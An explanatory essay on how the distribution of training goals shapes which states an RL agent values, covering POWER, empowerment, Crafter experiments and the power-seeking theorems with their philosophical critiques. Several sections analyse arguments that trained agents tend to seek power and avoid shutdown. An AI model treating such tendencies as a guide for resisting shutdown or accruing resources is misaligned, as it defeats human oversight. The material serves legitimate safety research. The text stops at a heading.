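# Goals proposed by people and language models compared with uniformly drawn goals: which states come to look broadly useful

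## How the choice of training goals shapes what an agent values

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. In the simplest case the agent has a single task, but many agents train on a large collection of goals and get a new one for each attempt. A rule can pick these goals at random from a list, people can write them, and in recent years researchers have also had language models suggest them.

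The source of an agent's training goals matters because some situations help with nearly everything. Money, tools, good health and a central location are useful for many projects, so an agent trained on many goals may come to rate such situations highly whatever its next task is. How highly it rates them depends on which goals came up in training and how often. People and language models may well propose gathering resources and building capabilities more often than a uniform draw would. Whether agents trained on those proposals rate power-like situations any higher also depends on how agents learn values.

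### States, rewards and goals

A delivery robot might work in a flat where the hallway has doors to the kitchen, bathroom, bedroom and study, and a balcony opens off the bedroom. A *state* describes the current situation, here just which of the six places the robot is in. An *action* is a move through a door. The *reward* is a number that follows each action, such as 1 when the robot arrives where it should and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state.

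Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise the total, called the *return*: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The *value* of a state is the return the agent can expect from there onwards. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the kitchen. From the hallway it arrives on its first move, so the return is 1. From the balcony it needs three moves, so the reward comes two steps later and the return is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

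An agent can also be trained on many goals, with a new one for each attempt. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual formal version. Every goal has its own reward function. Each episode, meaning one attempt from start to finish, begins with a randomly drawn starting state and goal, and the goal stays fixed until the episode ends. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes both the state and the goal as input. A *goal-conditioned value function*, V(s, g), estimates how much reward the agent will collect from state s when pursuing goal g. One could train a separate estimator for every goal, but a single network that takes the goal as an input can cover all the goals, as the overview *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) explains.

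According to *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), V(s, g) is commonly read either as a distance, the number of steps between the agent and its goal, or as a scaled probability that the agent will be at the goal later. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards for reaching a goal within a time window, reaching it at an exact moment and returning to it repeatedly, and proves that the best policies can differ. In its example, a traveller at a river can jump, with an 8% chance of success, or take the slower bridge. A state can be good for reaching many goals quickly but poor for reaching them reliably.

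### What the frequency of a goal changes

The *goal prior* is the probability distribution from which an agent's training goals are drawn. A *uniform prior* gives every goal in a stated set the same probability. Equal weighting is also the default when an agent trains on a fixed list of tasks. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) describes the standard objective as the plain average of the returns across the list.

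For an ideal learner that sees its goal, the prior over goals doesn't change the best way to reach any one of them. The shortest way to the kitchen is the same whether the kitchen is the goal every day or once a year. Modirshanechi and colleagues define the optimal value for each goal separately and use the prior only afterwards, to weight the goals in an average.

How often each goal appears in training does matter for real learners, which are networks with limited capacity and limited data. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, typically the squared difference between its estimate and a target that depends on the rewards it has observed. If goal g supplies a share p(g) of the training samples, the total loss is the sum over goals of p(g) × L(g), where L(g) is the average error on that goal. An error on a goal with a 40% share therefore adds forty times as much to the total loss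 as an equal error on a goal with a 1% share. When the network cannot fit every goal, its accuracy suffers first on the rare ones.

The effect is larger still for a value function that never receives the goal. Suppose the robot reads its card and goes straight to the right room, but the part of the program that estimates value has no access to the card. For each state, the estimator can output only one number, v, although the return R(g) varies with the errand. Training minimises the sum of p(g) × (v − R(g))². Setting the derivative to zero gives v = the sum of p(g) × R(g), which is the mean return weighted by how often each goal comes up. If the four rooms are equally likely, the estimate for the hallway is 1. For the balcony it is (1 + 0.81 + 0.81 + 0.81) / 4, or about 0.86, although the return on any single errand is either 1 or 0.81.

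This weighted mean is the *average value* of a state, and the difference between two states under one goal prior is their *value gap*, here 0.14 in favour of the hallway. (Strictly, the estimator averages over the goals that bring the agent to a given state. If the robot only ever stands on the balcony during bedroom errands, the balcony's estimate will reflect bedroom errands.)

If the card is also hidden from the policy, the robot must try the rooms one after another, returning to the hallway between them, and it reaches them on moves one, three, five and seven. Its average return from the hallway falls to about 0.75. The average from the balcony is also about 0.75, because the first move takes the robot into the bedroom and the rest of the search is the same. In this flat, the central position gives no advantage to an agent that does not know where it is going. According to *Bayesian multitask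 inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), a single policy that is optimal for a whole distribution of reward functions ignores the differences among tasks. Flexibility helps only when the agent can act on those differences.

Few practical agents are completely unaware of their goals. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), Du, Watkins and colleagues trained agents on goals suggested by a language model, and showed the goals to only some of the agents. Seeing the goals gave no significant advantage during pretraining. The researchers suggest that an agent might infer the goals from its surroundings, which seems plausible because the language model based its suggestions on a description of those surroundings.

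The prior over goals that shapes learning also differs somewhat from the one a researcher writes down. Andrychowicz and colleagues store each episode at least twice, once with its original goal and again with goals that the agent happened to achieve, such as the state in which the episode ended. They tested this relabelling on a row of n bits, where the agent flips one bit at a time to match a target drawn uniformly from all possible rows. A standard algorithm solved the task only up to n = 13 without relabelling, but up to n = 50 with it. Although the targets were still drawn uniformly, much of the useful signal came from rows that the agent had happened to reach.

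Other systems mix their goals by design. *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) trains its value function with the agent's current state as the goal 20% of the time, a later state 50% of the time and a random state from the dataset the other 30%. Learned values depend on the *effective goal distribution*, meaning the goals that shape learning after filtering, failure, repetition and relabelling.

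### Broadly useful states and empowerment

The hallway is a small example of a *broadly useful state*, a power-like state from which an agent can reach many different goals quickly or reliably. Having a full purse or a charged battery is another. One way to measure a state's usefulness is to average over goals. POWER, a measure devised by Turner and co-authors, averages the state's optimal value over a distribution of reward functions.

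*Empowerment*, by contrast, needs no goal prior. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes it as an attempt to capture what accumulating money, leading a gang and staying healthy have in common, which is control over one's environment. Empowerment is a channel capacity, a quantity from communication theory, where the agent's action A is the message and the resulting state S′ is what the receiver sees. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits that the outcome reveals about the action, and empowerment is its largest value over all ways of choosing actions. In the hallway the robot has four moves with four distinct results, so its one-step empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. On the balcony it has one move and one result, which gives 0 bits.

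Because empowerment is defined by a maximisation, it measures what the agent could do from a state, regardless of what it actually does. It depends on the state, the available actions and how the world responds, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that it is not a property of the policy.

In one special case, empowerment and an average over goals rank states identically. Modirshanechi and colleagues consider a deterministic world in which every state is a possible goal, all goals are equally likely, and the agent must arrive in exactly K steps. If the agent can reach n of the N states in that time, its best average value is n/N and its empowerment is log n, both of which rise with n. For one-step journeys in the flat, the hallway has an average value of 4/6 and an empowerment of 2 bits, while the balcony has 1/6 and 0 bits. Empowerment can therefore rank states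 as a uniform prior over goal states would, even though it is defined without goals.

The agreement no longer holds once the goals cover only part of what an agent can influence. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give the example of a machine that can offer a person either of two interfaces. The first provides seven working switches for three steps but blocks the way to all four of the person's possible goals. The second freezes the switches but opens the way to the goals. Moving from the first interface to the second lowers empowerment from 9 bits to about 3.7 bits and raises the chance of attaining each goal from zero to one.

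That case is deliberately extreme. In 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a mean rank correlation of 0.58 between empowerment and a score that increases with the average chance of attaining a goal. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Every outcome in those environments was also a possible goal, which favours agreement between the two measures. A player who gains empowerment has therefore probably moved to a state with a higher average value.

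### Crafter and Minecraft

Much of the relevant evidence comes from two video games, Minecraft and Crafter. Minecraft is a three-dimensional game with many resources, tools and monsters, set in randomly generated landscapes that players can dig up and rebuild. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a similar but simpler two-dimensional game designed for research, partly because Minecraft was slow to run and had no obvious way to score an agent. Each Crafter episode takes place in a new world of 64 by 64 squares with grassland, forests, lakes, mountains and caves. The player has to eat, drink, sleep and fend off zombies and skeletons, and can collect materials and make tools from them.

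Both games have a *tech tree*, the order in which a player must obtain materials and tools, each making later ones possible. In Crafter, collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Making that pickaxe takes wood, coal and iron, with a table and a furnace nearby. The furnace takes stone, and the player can mine stone only after making a wooden pickaxe at a table. A player further along the tree therefore has options that a new player lacks. The hallway in the flat also opens up options, but in these games the player carries the advantage in an inventory.

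Hafner marks progress with 22 achievements, among them collecting resources, building tools, finding food and water, defeating monsters and waking up safely after sleep. Some achievements depend on others. In the version with rewards, an agent earns one point the first time it unlocks each achievement in an episode. Researchers can also leave the rewards out. In *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026) gave people the game with no objective or visible score, so researchers could see what people do when nobody sets them a goal.

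The achievements also show why a uniform prior means little until one names the set of goals it covers. A person wrote Hafner's list of 22 achievements, and it already contains plenty of collecting and toolmaking, so a uniform draw from it will often pick such goals. For one of their comparison agents, Du and colleagues drew uniformly from a much looser set, every goal their version of the game could express, including absurd ones such as drinking a tree. The same proposer could look acquisitive compared with the looser set but quite ordinary compared with the 22 achievements.

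### The question, in two parts

A *goal proposer* is a person, language model or rule that supplies or filters the goals. There is good reason to expect that people and language models do not propose goals uniformly. Du and colleagues point out that people do not explore possible outcomes evenly but start with those that common sense suggests are plausibly useful. Usefulness covers more than acquisition, however, so it is still unclear whether these proposers favour acquisition goals, such as collecting iron, and capability goals, such as making a pickaxe, more than a uniform prior over a named set does. If they do, a further question is whether this preference widens the value gap between broadly useful states and ordinary ones.

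A proposer can strongly favor acquisition goals and still leave the gap in value unchanged, or even narrow it. For example, two Crafter players may be equally healthy and stand in the same spot, but only one holds an iron pickaxe. Collecting wood is an acquisition goal, but it requires no tool, so a proposer who keeps asking for wood raises the average value of both positions about equally. Making an iron pickaxe is a capability goal, but Crafter rewards only the first unlock in an episode, so the player who has already made one gets no further reward from that goal. Only a goal that requires the pickaxe, such as collecting a diamond, gives the player who holds it the higher value. Even then, the agent has to succeed sometimes, because if it never obtains a diamond in training, the return it observes for that goal is zero from both positions.

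The gap can also widen when none of the goals are about acquiring resources. "Defeat a skeleton" mentions no resource, but a player with a sword can do it more easily than one without. So the effect of a proposed goal depends less on its wording than on how much easier it is to achieve from the broadly useful state than from the ordinary one.

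## What uniform goal priors assume and what has been proved about them

Showing that people or language models favour acquisition goals requires a baseline for comparison, usually a uniform prior over goals. But researchers call at least four different priors uniform, and the choice among them can change which of two states comes out better. The best-known theorem in the area covers every goal prior, uniform or not, but in a weaker sense than the paper's title suggests.

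### Four priors called uniform

The simplest uniform prior makes every state equally likely to be the target. Modirshanechi and colleagues used it for the special case in which empowerment and average value rank states identically. Another uniform prior gives the same probability to every goal a vocabulary can express, sensible or not, as Du and colleagues did for one of their comparison agents. A uniform prior can also cover only the tasks on a designer's list, such as Crafter's 22 achievements. A final version has no target and instead gives every state a random reward, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

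Suppose a player has to choose between a workshop and a forest. In the workshop the player can make a pickaxe or a sword and always succeeds. In the forest the player can look for berries, mushrooms, herbs or honey, but half of all searches find nothing. Counting "nothing", there are seven possible results. If each is equally likely to be the target, the average value of the workshop is 2/7, because the player can get two of the seven there for certain. The average value of the forest is 2.5/7, because the player can get five of the seven there, each with a chance of one half.

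If the goals are instead phrases that combine "find" or "make" with one of the six items, six of the twelve are impossible, such as "make mushrooms". The player can achieve two of the goals for certain in the workshop and four with a chance of one half in the forest, so the two places tie at 2/12. The forest no longer leads because no phrase describes coming home with nothing. If a designer's list contained only the pickaxe, the sword and the berries, the workshop would lead by 2/3 to 1/6.

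If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the best of n outcomes is worth n/(n + 1) on average. In the workshop, the player takes the better of two results, worth 2/3. In the forest, the player looks for the best of four items, worth 4/5, but half the time ends up with "nothing", an outcome whose own reward averages 1/2. The forest is therefore worth 0.65 on average, slightly less than the workshop.

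| What the prior is uniform over | Workshop | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Seven results as targets | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Twelve phrases | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Three listed tasks | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Random reward for each result | 0.67 | 0.65 |

When there is a single target, every item in the forest counts equally, but when rewards are random, each extra item adds less than the one before. The fourth item, for example, raises the average best reward only from 0.75 to 0.8.

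Impossible goals shrink the value gap between two states but never change which state ranks higher, since the agent can't achieve them from either. If a vocabulary has nine impossible goals for every possible one, the gap is a tenth of what it would be over the possible goals alone.

### How POWER is calculated

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to settle a dispute about AI. Some researchers expected highly capable agents to seek resources and control whatever their goals, and others thought that this merely projected human instincts onto machines. In the model that Turner and colleagues use, each state has a reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. For a state s, their measure is

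POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V_opt(s, R) − R(s)], with R drawn from D.

Here R is one reward function, which assigns a reward to every state. D, the goal prior, is the probability distribution from which R is drawn. V_opt(s, R) is the optimal value, the return from s onwards if the agent follows the best policy for R. E is the average over D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot control. The later rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns their weighted sum into an average reward per step. Without that factor, the measure would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

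With independent rewards between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can also move to one other state and stay there, it can choose the higher of two draws, and POWER rises to 2/3. Turner and colleagues also calculate an intermediate case in which the agent can visit the other state but must return after each step there. The first state's POWER is then about 0.59 when γ is 0.9.

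The formula for POWER includes the goal prior D, so a state's POWER is undefined until someone chooses D. If every goal drawn from D rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER.

The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy. Few would say that a person has the power to win the lottery just because some policy has them buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version, based on the policies an agent knows. In their example, going left leads to a choice of two final states and going right to a choice of three, but two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform random rewards and γ close to 1, the original measure gives 3/4 for the right and 2/3 for the left. An agent that has found only the easy state on the right can expect 1/2 there,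 and does better on the left. Learned values are closer to this second measure, because a goal the agent never achieves in training adds nothing to the returns it observes.

### Orbits and the main theorem

POWER depends on D, so Turner and colleagues needed a way to compare states without settling on one D. They define the *orbit* of a reward distribution as the set of all distributions one can get from it by permuting which states get which rewards. They say a claim holds for "most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members support it as contradict it.

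Suppose a robot can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor and then settle permanently in the library or the garden. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 0.5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Being off gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four, so entering the corridor is the better choice in four of the six permutations.

The same count works for a whole goal prior. Suppose the building closes early, so that 80% of the robot's goals reward only being off, 15% the library and 5% the garden. The orbit again has six members, which assign the shares 80, 15 and 5 to the three outcomes in every possible order. In four of them, the 80% goes to the library or the garden, and entering the corridor is optimal for most goals. In the other two, which include the robot's actual prior, the 80% goes to being off. Ignoring delays, being off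 has an average value of 0.8 under the actual prior, and the corridor has 0.2.

The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. It compares two sets of long-run behaviours, where a behaviour is the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state. The symmetry condition is that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some pairs of states turns every behaviour in the smaller set into a behaviour in the larger. Behaviours in the two sets must also share no states with any behaviour outside them that could be the only optimal one for some reward function. If both conditions hold, then for every reward distribution, at least half of the distributions in its orbit make the larger set at least as likely as the smaller to contain an optimal behaviour.

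For the robot, the larger set is the library and the garden, and the smaller set is being off. Swapping "off" with "library" gives the required copy and shows why the theorem is true. If being off is optimal more often under some distribution, exchanging the rewards of those two outcomes gives a distribution under which the corridor is optimal more often. The exchange never turns two different distributions into the same one, so the distributions that favour being off can't outnumber those that favour the corridor. Turner and colleagues prove a similar result for POWER that holds at every discount factor, but it requires a stricter symmetry that few environments have.

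These results are counts of permutations, so they don't show where a particular distribution falls, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. They weight every member of an orbit equally but note that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

For some priors, the theorem does give a definite answer. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, permuting the states leaves the prior unchanged, so its orbit has a single member and the theorem must hold for it. The same is true of a uniform prior over target states. With either prior, the robot's best outcome is a room with probability 2/3. A prior based on a designer's task list or a set of phrases usually lacks this symmetry, and its place in the orbit depends on what the list or vocabulary contains. Even so, the robot's goals must be quite lopsided for being off to be optimal more often than the corridor.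 If each goal targets one outcome and each of the three outcomes has a probability below one half, the corridor is optimal more often in all six permutations.

More options make the count more one-sided. With ten rooms instead of two, only one permutation in eleven assigns the 80% share to being off. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes general results of this kind, in which the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. But adding rooms would not change the goals of a robot whose building closes early.

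The choice of distribution can reverse which action is most often optimal. In one small environment, Turner and colleagues put all the probability on a reward function that gives reward only in the first state on the left, so going left is certain to be optimal. Moving that reward to the first state on the right makes going right optimal instead, with the same certainty.

An action that leads to higher POWER is not always optimal more often. In another of their environments, with independent uniform rewards, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while the other leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. POWER is a mean, so a few large gains can raise it even when going to the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. A value gap is a difference between means and has the same limitation.

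### Impartial priors that disagree

A goal prior may only need to be impartial, with no outcome more likely than another to be the one the agent wants. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) studies such priors. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if swapping the outcomes leaves its probability unchanged, the prior rules out no range of functions, and the agent almost certainly cares about something.

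Some comparisons have the same result under every such prior. If one position offers every probability distribution over outcomes that another offers, and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney points out that real options are rarely related this way, because most choices rule something out.

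In other cases impartial priors disagree, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can fit them all. Here is a version of the proof with four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and then get one of the other three at random. The other lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. Suppose the agent finds three outcomes perfect and one worthless, with each outcome equally likely to be the worthless one. Ruling that one out guarantees a utility of 1, while raising the chance of a good outcome gives only 5/6. If instead a single outcome is perfect and the other three are worthless, ruling one out gives 1/3 and raising the chance of the perfect one gives 1/2. (These two priors do rule some utility functions out, but priors that rule out none can come as close to them as one likes.)

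Training goals can differ in the same way. "Collect a diamond" gives the agent one specific thing to achieve, while "stay away from zombies" leaves it free to do nearly anything else. Two proposers could mention every object in the game equally often and still make different states look powerful, because one proposes mostly things to achieve and the other mostly things to avoid.

### Objections about where goals come from

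Another philosopher, Thorstad (2024), objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design agents, which Thorstad calls designer neutrality. Counting every possible reward function doesn't settle the question that matters, which is how agents will behave given the choices that designers actually make.

Thorstad considers two readings of "most". The first describes the agent's own situation, but an agent that maximises expected reward has already taken its uncertainty about its rewards into account, and permutations beyond that don't affect what it does. The second is that the designers or the environment could easily have been different, and the agent would then have learned something like a permuted reward. This reading does bear on behaviour, but it needs evidence that designers really are so likely to miss the reward they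 intended.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point with someone who can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values gives a person who would rather rob her, but few people have values anything like that. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more permutations that favour a crime without making a crime much more likely. Upbringing doesn't assign values at random, and Thorstad expects that training in reasonably well-chosen environments won't either.

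Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They agree that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Both sides accept that human choices are not random draws from an orbit. They disagree about how much those choices reduce power-seeking, which can't be settled by counting more reward functions.

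Thorstad's second argument is that the count depends on what is treated as a separate outcome. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can wander forever counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, going there is the better choice under most permutations. If agents would really choose Dreamland, there is an easy technical fix for the danger of agents that resist shutdown. If instead a sensible agent would value all those similar states alike, the original count no longer supports much either.

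If the robot can choose among three ways of being off, with the screen dark, dim or blinking, there are five final outcomes instead of three. Under independent random rewards, the chance that the best outcome is some form of being off rises from 1/3 to 3/5, although the added distinctions matter to no one. A uniform prior therefore depends on how finely someone has divided the world into outcomes. When goals are expressed in words, the vocabulary determines that division, so a proposer who has just one phrase for being off will not produce this effect.

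In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's desires assign a random number to each way the world might turn out. Each number has the same expected value, is distributed symmetrically around it, and is independent of the others. In a single decision between two acts, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one. With n acts, the agent chooses each with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts.

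A preference for keeping options open appears once decisions come in sequence. Gallow imagines a series of prizes, one a day, where taking a prize ends the game. An agent that looks ahead compares the first prize with the best of the later ones. With ten prizes, the first is the best only one time in ten, so the agent waits nine times in ten.

However, a tendency towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Random desires, drawn from a normal distribution, make the agent much more likely to play, because many more plans begin with playing. Gallow concludes that random desires give only weak support to the idea that a highly intelligent machine would be a catastrophe by default.

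The weakest of these assumptions is that the numbers are independent. People who like berries tend to like mushrooms too, and someone who wants an iron pickaxe probably wants iron. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that his probability distribution over desires is the right part to object to, but asked critics which distribution he should use instead. The request is fair, because a critic who rejects uniformity without naming an alternative can't make a prediction. In the paper, Gallow calls for empirical work on the desires that future AI systems are likely to have.

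### Agents that have been through training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) add training to the theory in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They define the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these goals. They then prove that, in a new situation where the agent can choose whether to shut down, it is likely to avoid shutdown. Training rewards do little to constrain the agent's goals in situations it never met, so many different goals remain possible.

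They assume, for simplicity, that training picks a goal uniformly from this set, but a real network may learn some compatible goals far more readily than others. If a robot has always received a reward for switching itself off at closing time, "be off after closing" and "be off after closing, except in buildings with a garden" may fit its training equally well, but they are hardly equally likely to be what it learned. The proof shows that training need not remove the tendency to avoid shutdown, but how likely a particular agent is to have that tendency depends on how it generalises.

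Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop a different assumption, that the agent acts optimally. They study *retargetable* decision-making procedures, roughly meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent to other outcomes. They find that retargetability is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies in a wide range of procedures, including some that learn from experience. They also apply the idea to learned behaviour in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. This answers the complaint that real agents are rarely optimal, but not Thorstad's objection about designers, because the result is still about most settings and people don't choose settings at random.

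These disputes are hard to resolve because they concern the goals that future agents will end up with, which nobody can yet inspect. The goals that researchers give an agent in training are much easier to study, because a researcher can record them, count how often each one comes up and test from which states the agent can achieve it. For the robot in the building that closes early, a list of its errands is enough to establish that being off has the higher average value, regardless of which state has the higher value under the other five permutations.

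## How moving probability between goals changes a state's average value

A value gap is a weighted average over goals, so we can calculate exactly how much it changes when a proposer makes some goals more likely and others less likely.

### A sum over goals

For two states a and b, let the *per-goal gap* d(g) = V(a, g) − V(b, g) be the advantage of starting from a when pursuing goal g. Under a goal prior q, the value gap is

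D(q) = the sum over goals of q(g) × d(g).

If an agent already knows the best route to every goal, its gap for each goal doesn't depend on the prior over goals. Moving probability between goals therefore changes only the weight each gap gets in the average.

Suppose a player can start in a workshop or in a meadow and there are 20 possible goals. Four of them are tools, which lie 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps from the workshop and two steps further from the meadow. The other 16 are outdoor goals, such as picking a certain flower, and each is 2 steps from both places. With a discount factor of 0.9, let a goal n steps away be worth 0.9ⁿ. (Unlike the example of the robot in the flat, this discounts the last step too, which makes no difference to the comparison.)

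The nearest tool is worth 0.9 from the workshop and 0.9³ = 0.729 from the meadow, a gap of 0.171. The gaps for the other three tools are 0.154, 0.139 and 0.125, and every outdoor goal is worth the same from both places. The gaps add up to 0.588. If all 20 goals are equally likely, the workshop's average value is higher by 0.588/20, or about 0.029. If a proposer puts 20% of the probability on each of the four tools, the difference rises to 0.2 × 0.588, or about 0.118.

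The workshop's average value falls from 0.803 to 0.781 because the tools are on average further away than the flowers. The meadow's falls much more, from 0.773 to 0.663, so the workshop stands out more even though its value has gone down.

Turner proves the corresponding fact about POWER. If a goal prior is a blend of two others, say 30% of one and 70% of the other, then a state's POWER under the blend is the weighted average of its POWER under each, with the same weights. So if the workshop has more POWER than the meadow under both priors, it also has more under any blend of them.

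### Why a narrow prior is not enough

Let u be the uniform prior over a set of N goals, so that u(g) = 1/N. Moving from u to another prior q over the same set changes the value gap by

D(q) − D(u) = the sum over goals of (q(g) − 1/N) × d(g) = N × Cov(q, d).

The covariance, Cov(q, d), measures whether a goal's probability and its gap tend to be high together. It is the average, over the N goals, of each goal's deviation from the average probability multiplied by its deviation from the average gap. The average probability is always 1/N, which is why that term appears in the sum. Subtracting the average gap from d makes no difference, since the deviations in probability add up to zero. In the example, the covariance is about 0.0044, and 20 times that is 0.088, roughly the difference between 0.029 and 0.118.

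The covariance is positive only if the extra probability tends to go to goals that the workshop helps with. Suppose an equally concentrated prior puts 80% on four outdoor goals and spreads the rest evenly over the other 16. The workshop's lead then shrinks to 0.007. If the prior is even narrower, with 80% on a single flower and 5% on each tool, the lead is 0.029, the same as under the uniform prior, because the tools still have 20% between them. A proposer that keeps repeating the same goals may therefore have no effect on the value gap.

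The *total variation distance* between two priors is the share of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Turner shows that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, a state's POWER changes by at most this distance. The gap between two states' average values changes by at most the distance times the difference between the largest and smallest per-goal gaps. Putting 80% on tools moves 60% of the probability, so the workshop's lead can grow by at most 0.6 × 0.171, or 0.103. It actually grows by 0.088. A proposer that moves 10% of the probability could add at most 0.017.

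In this layout no goal is easier to reach from the meadow, so the workshop leads under any prior that gives the tools some probability. If the 16 outdoor goals are moved so that each is 1 step from the meadow and 3 from the workshop, each has a gap of −0.171, and the meadow leads by 0.107 under the uniform prior. With 80% of the probability on tools, the workshop leads by 0.083. The order changes when the tools' share reaches about 54%, assuming that probability is spread evenly within each group. If a proposer gives the tools half the probability, which is 2.5 times their share under the uniform prior, the meadow still leads slightly.

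### Three meanings of "stand out"

The value gap is the most direct measure of how much a state stands out, but its size depends on the scale of the rewards. Turner shows that doubling every reward doubles each state's POWER without changing which actions are optimal. A gap of 0.118 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large the rewards are. Increasing the rewards for only some goals has a similar effect to making those goals more frequent, because the sum multiplies each goal's probability by its reward. If a researcher sets the reward for tools at twice the reward for flowers, tools count for more in the average even if both come up equally often.

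Rank is another measure. It does not depend on the scale, but a very small change can alter it. In one of Turner's examples, moving an arbitrarily small amount of reward from one state to another reverses which action is optimal.

One can also ask how much of the difference between two states is common to all goals. Call this the *common share*:

common share = (mean gap)² / mean of the squared gaps,

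with both means weighted by the goal prior. It is 100% if one state has the same advantage for every goal, and 0% if the advantages cancel out. It also has a practical meaning. A value estimator that never receives the goal can learn only the mean gap, and the common share is the fraction of the squared differences between the states that this single number accounts for.

| Outdoor goals | Goal prior | Workshop's lead | Common share |
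|---|---|---|---|
| Equally far from both | Uniform over 20 goals | 0.029 | 20% |
| Equally far from both | 80% on tools | 0.118 | 79% |
| Nearer the meadow | Uniform over 20 goals | −0.107 | 42% |
| Nearer the meadow | 80% on tools | 0.083 | 30% |

When the outdoor goals are equally far from both places, favouring tools raises both the lead and the common share. When they are nearer the meadow, favouring tools moves the workshop ahead of the meadow, a large change in rank, but shrinks both the gap between them and the common share. Whether the tool-heavy prior has made a state stand out more then depends on whether "stand out" means that the workshop ranks first or that one place is clearly better than the other.

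None of these measures captures how much the two places differ when each is better for some goals. For that, Turner uses the average absolute gap per goal, up to a scaling factor. With the outdoor goals nearer the meadow and a uniform prior, this average is 0.166. The meadow's lead is only 0.107 because the workshop's advantage for tools cancels part of the meadow's advantage for flowers.

### Goals the agent cannot achieve

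Adding impossible goals shrinks both the value gap between states and the common share, without changing the states' ranking. If impossible goals hold a fraction z of the probability, both measures fall to 1 − z times their original values. Under a uniform prior, adding 80 impossible goals to the original 20 reduces the workshop's lead from 0.029 to 0.006 and the common share from 20% to 4%.

Dilution by unachievable goals makes it hard to compare a language model with a uniform prior over everything a vocabulary can express. Here, a model that avoids nonsense would multiply the workshop's lead by five, even if it had no preference for tools. Giving the tools 80% of the remaining probability would multiply the lead by a further four. A fair test of a preference for acquisition therefore compares the model with a uniform prior over the achievable goals. The same caution applies to filters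 such as OMNI, which researchers tested on a list with many impossible tasks.

Goals that are merely too hard have the same effect on learned values for as long as the agent fails at them. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) turns Craftax, a game modelled partly on Crafter, into a test with 512 goals, and the simpler Craftax-Classic into one with 136. After a billion steps of training, one of the paper's stronger agents had a success rate of zero, to two decimal places, on 28 of the 136 goals. Those 28 were all the goals of holding iron or diamonds, making an iron pickaxe or an iron sword, holding six or more pieces of coal, or standing beside a ripe plant. On the full game, the same agent had a zero success rate on more than half of the goals.

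These failures are concentrated at the far end of the tech tree, where tools and materials matter most. In a game like this, an untrained agent's experience makes resources look less useful than they are, because the agent hasn't yet achieved the goals that require them.

### Acquisition as an end and as a means

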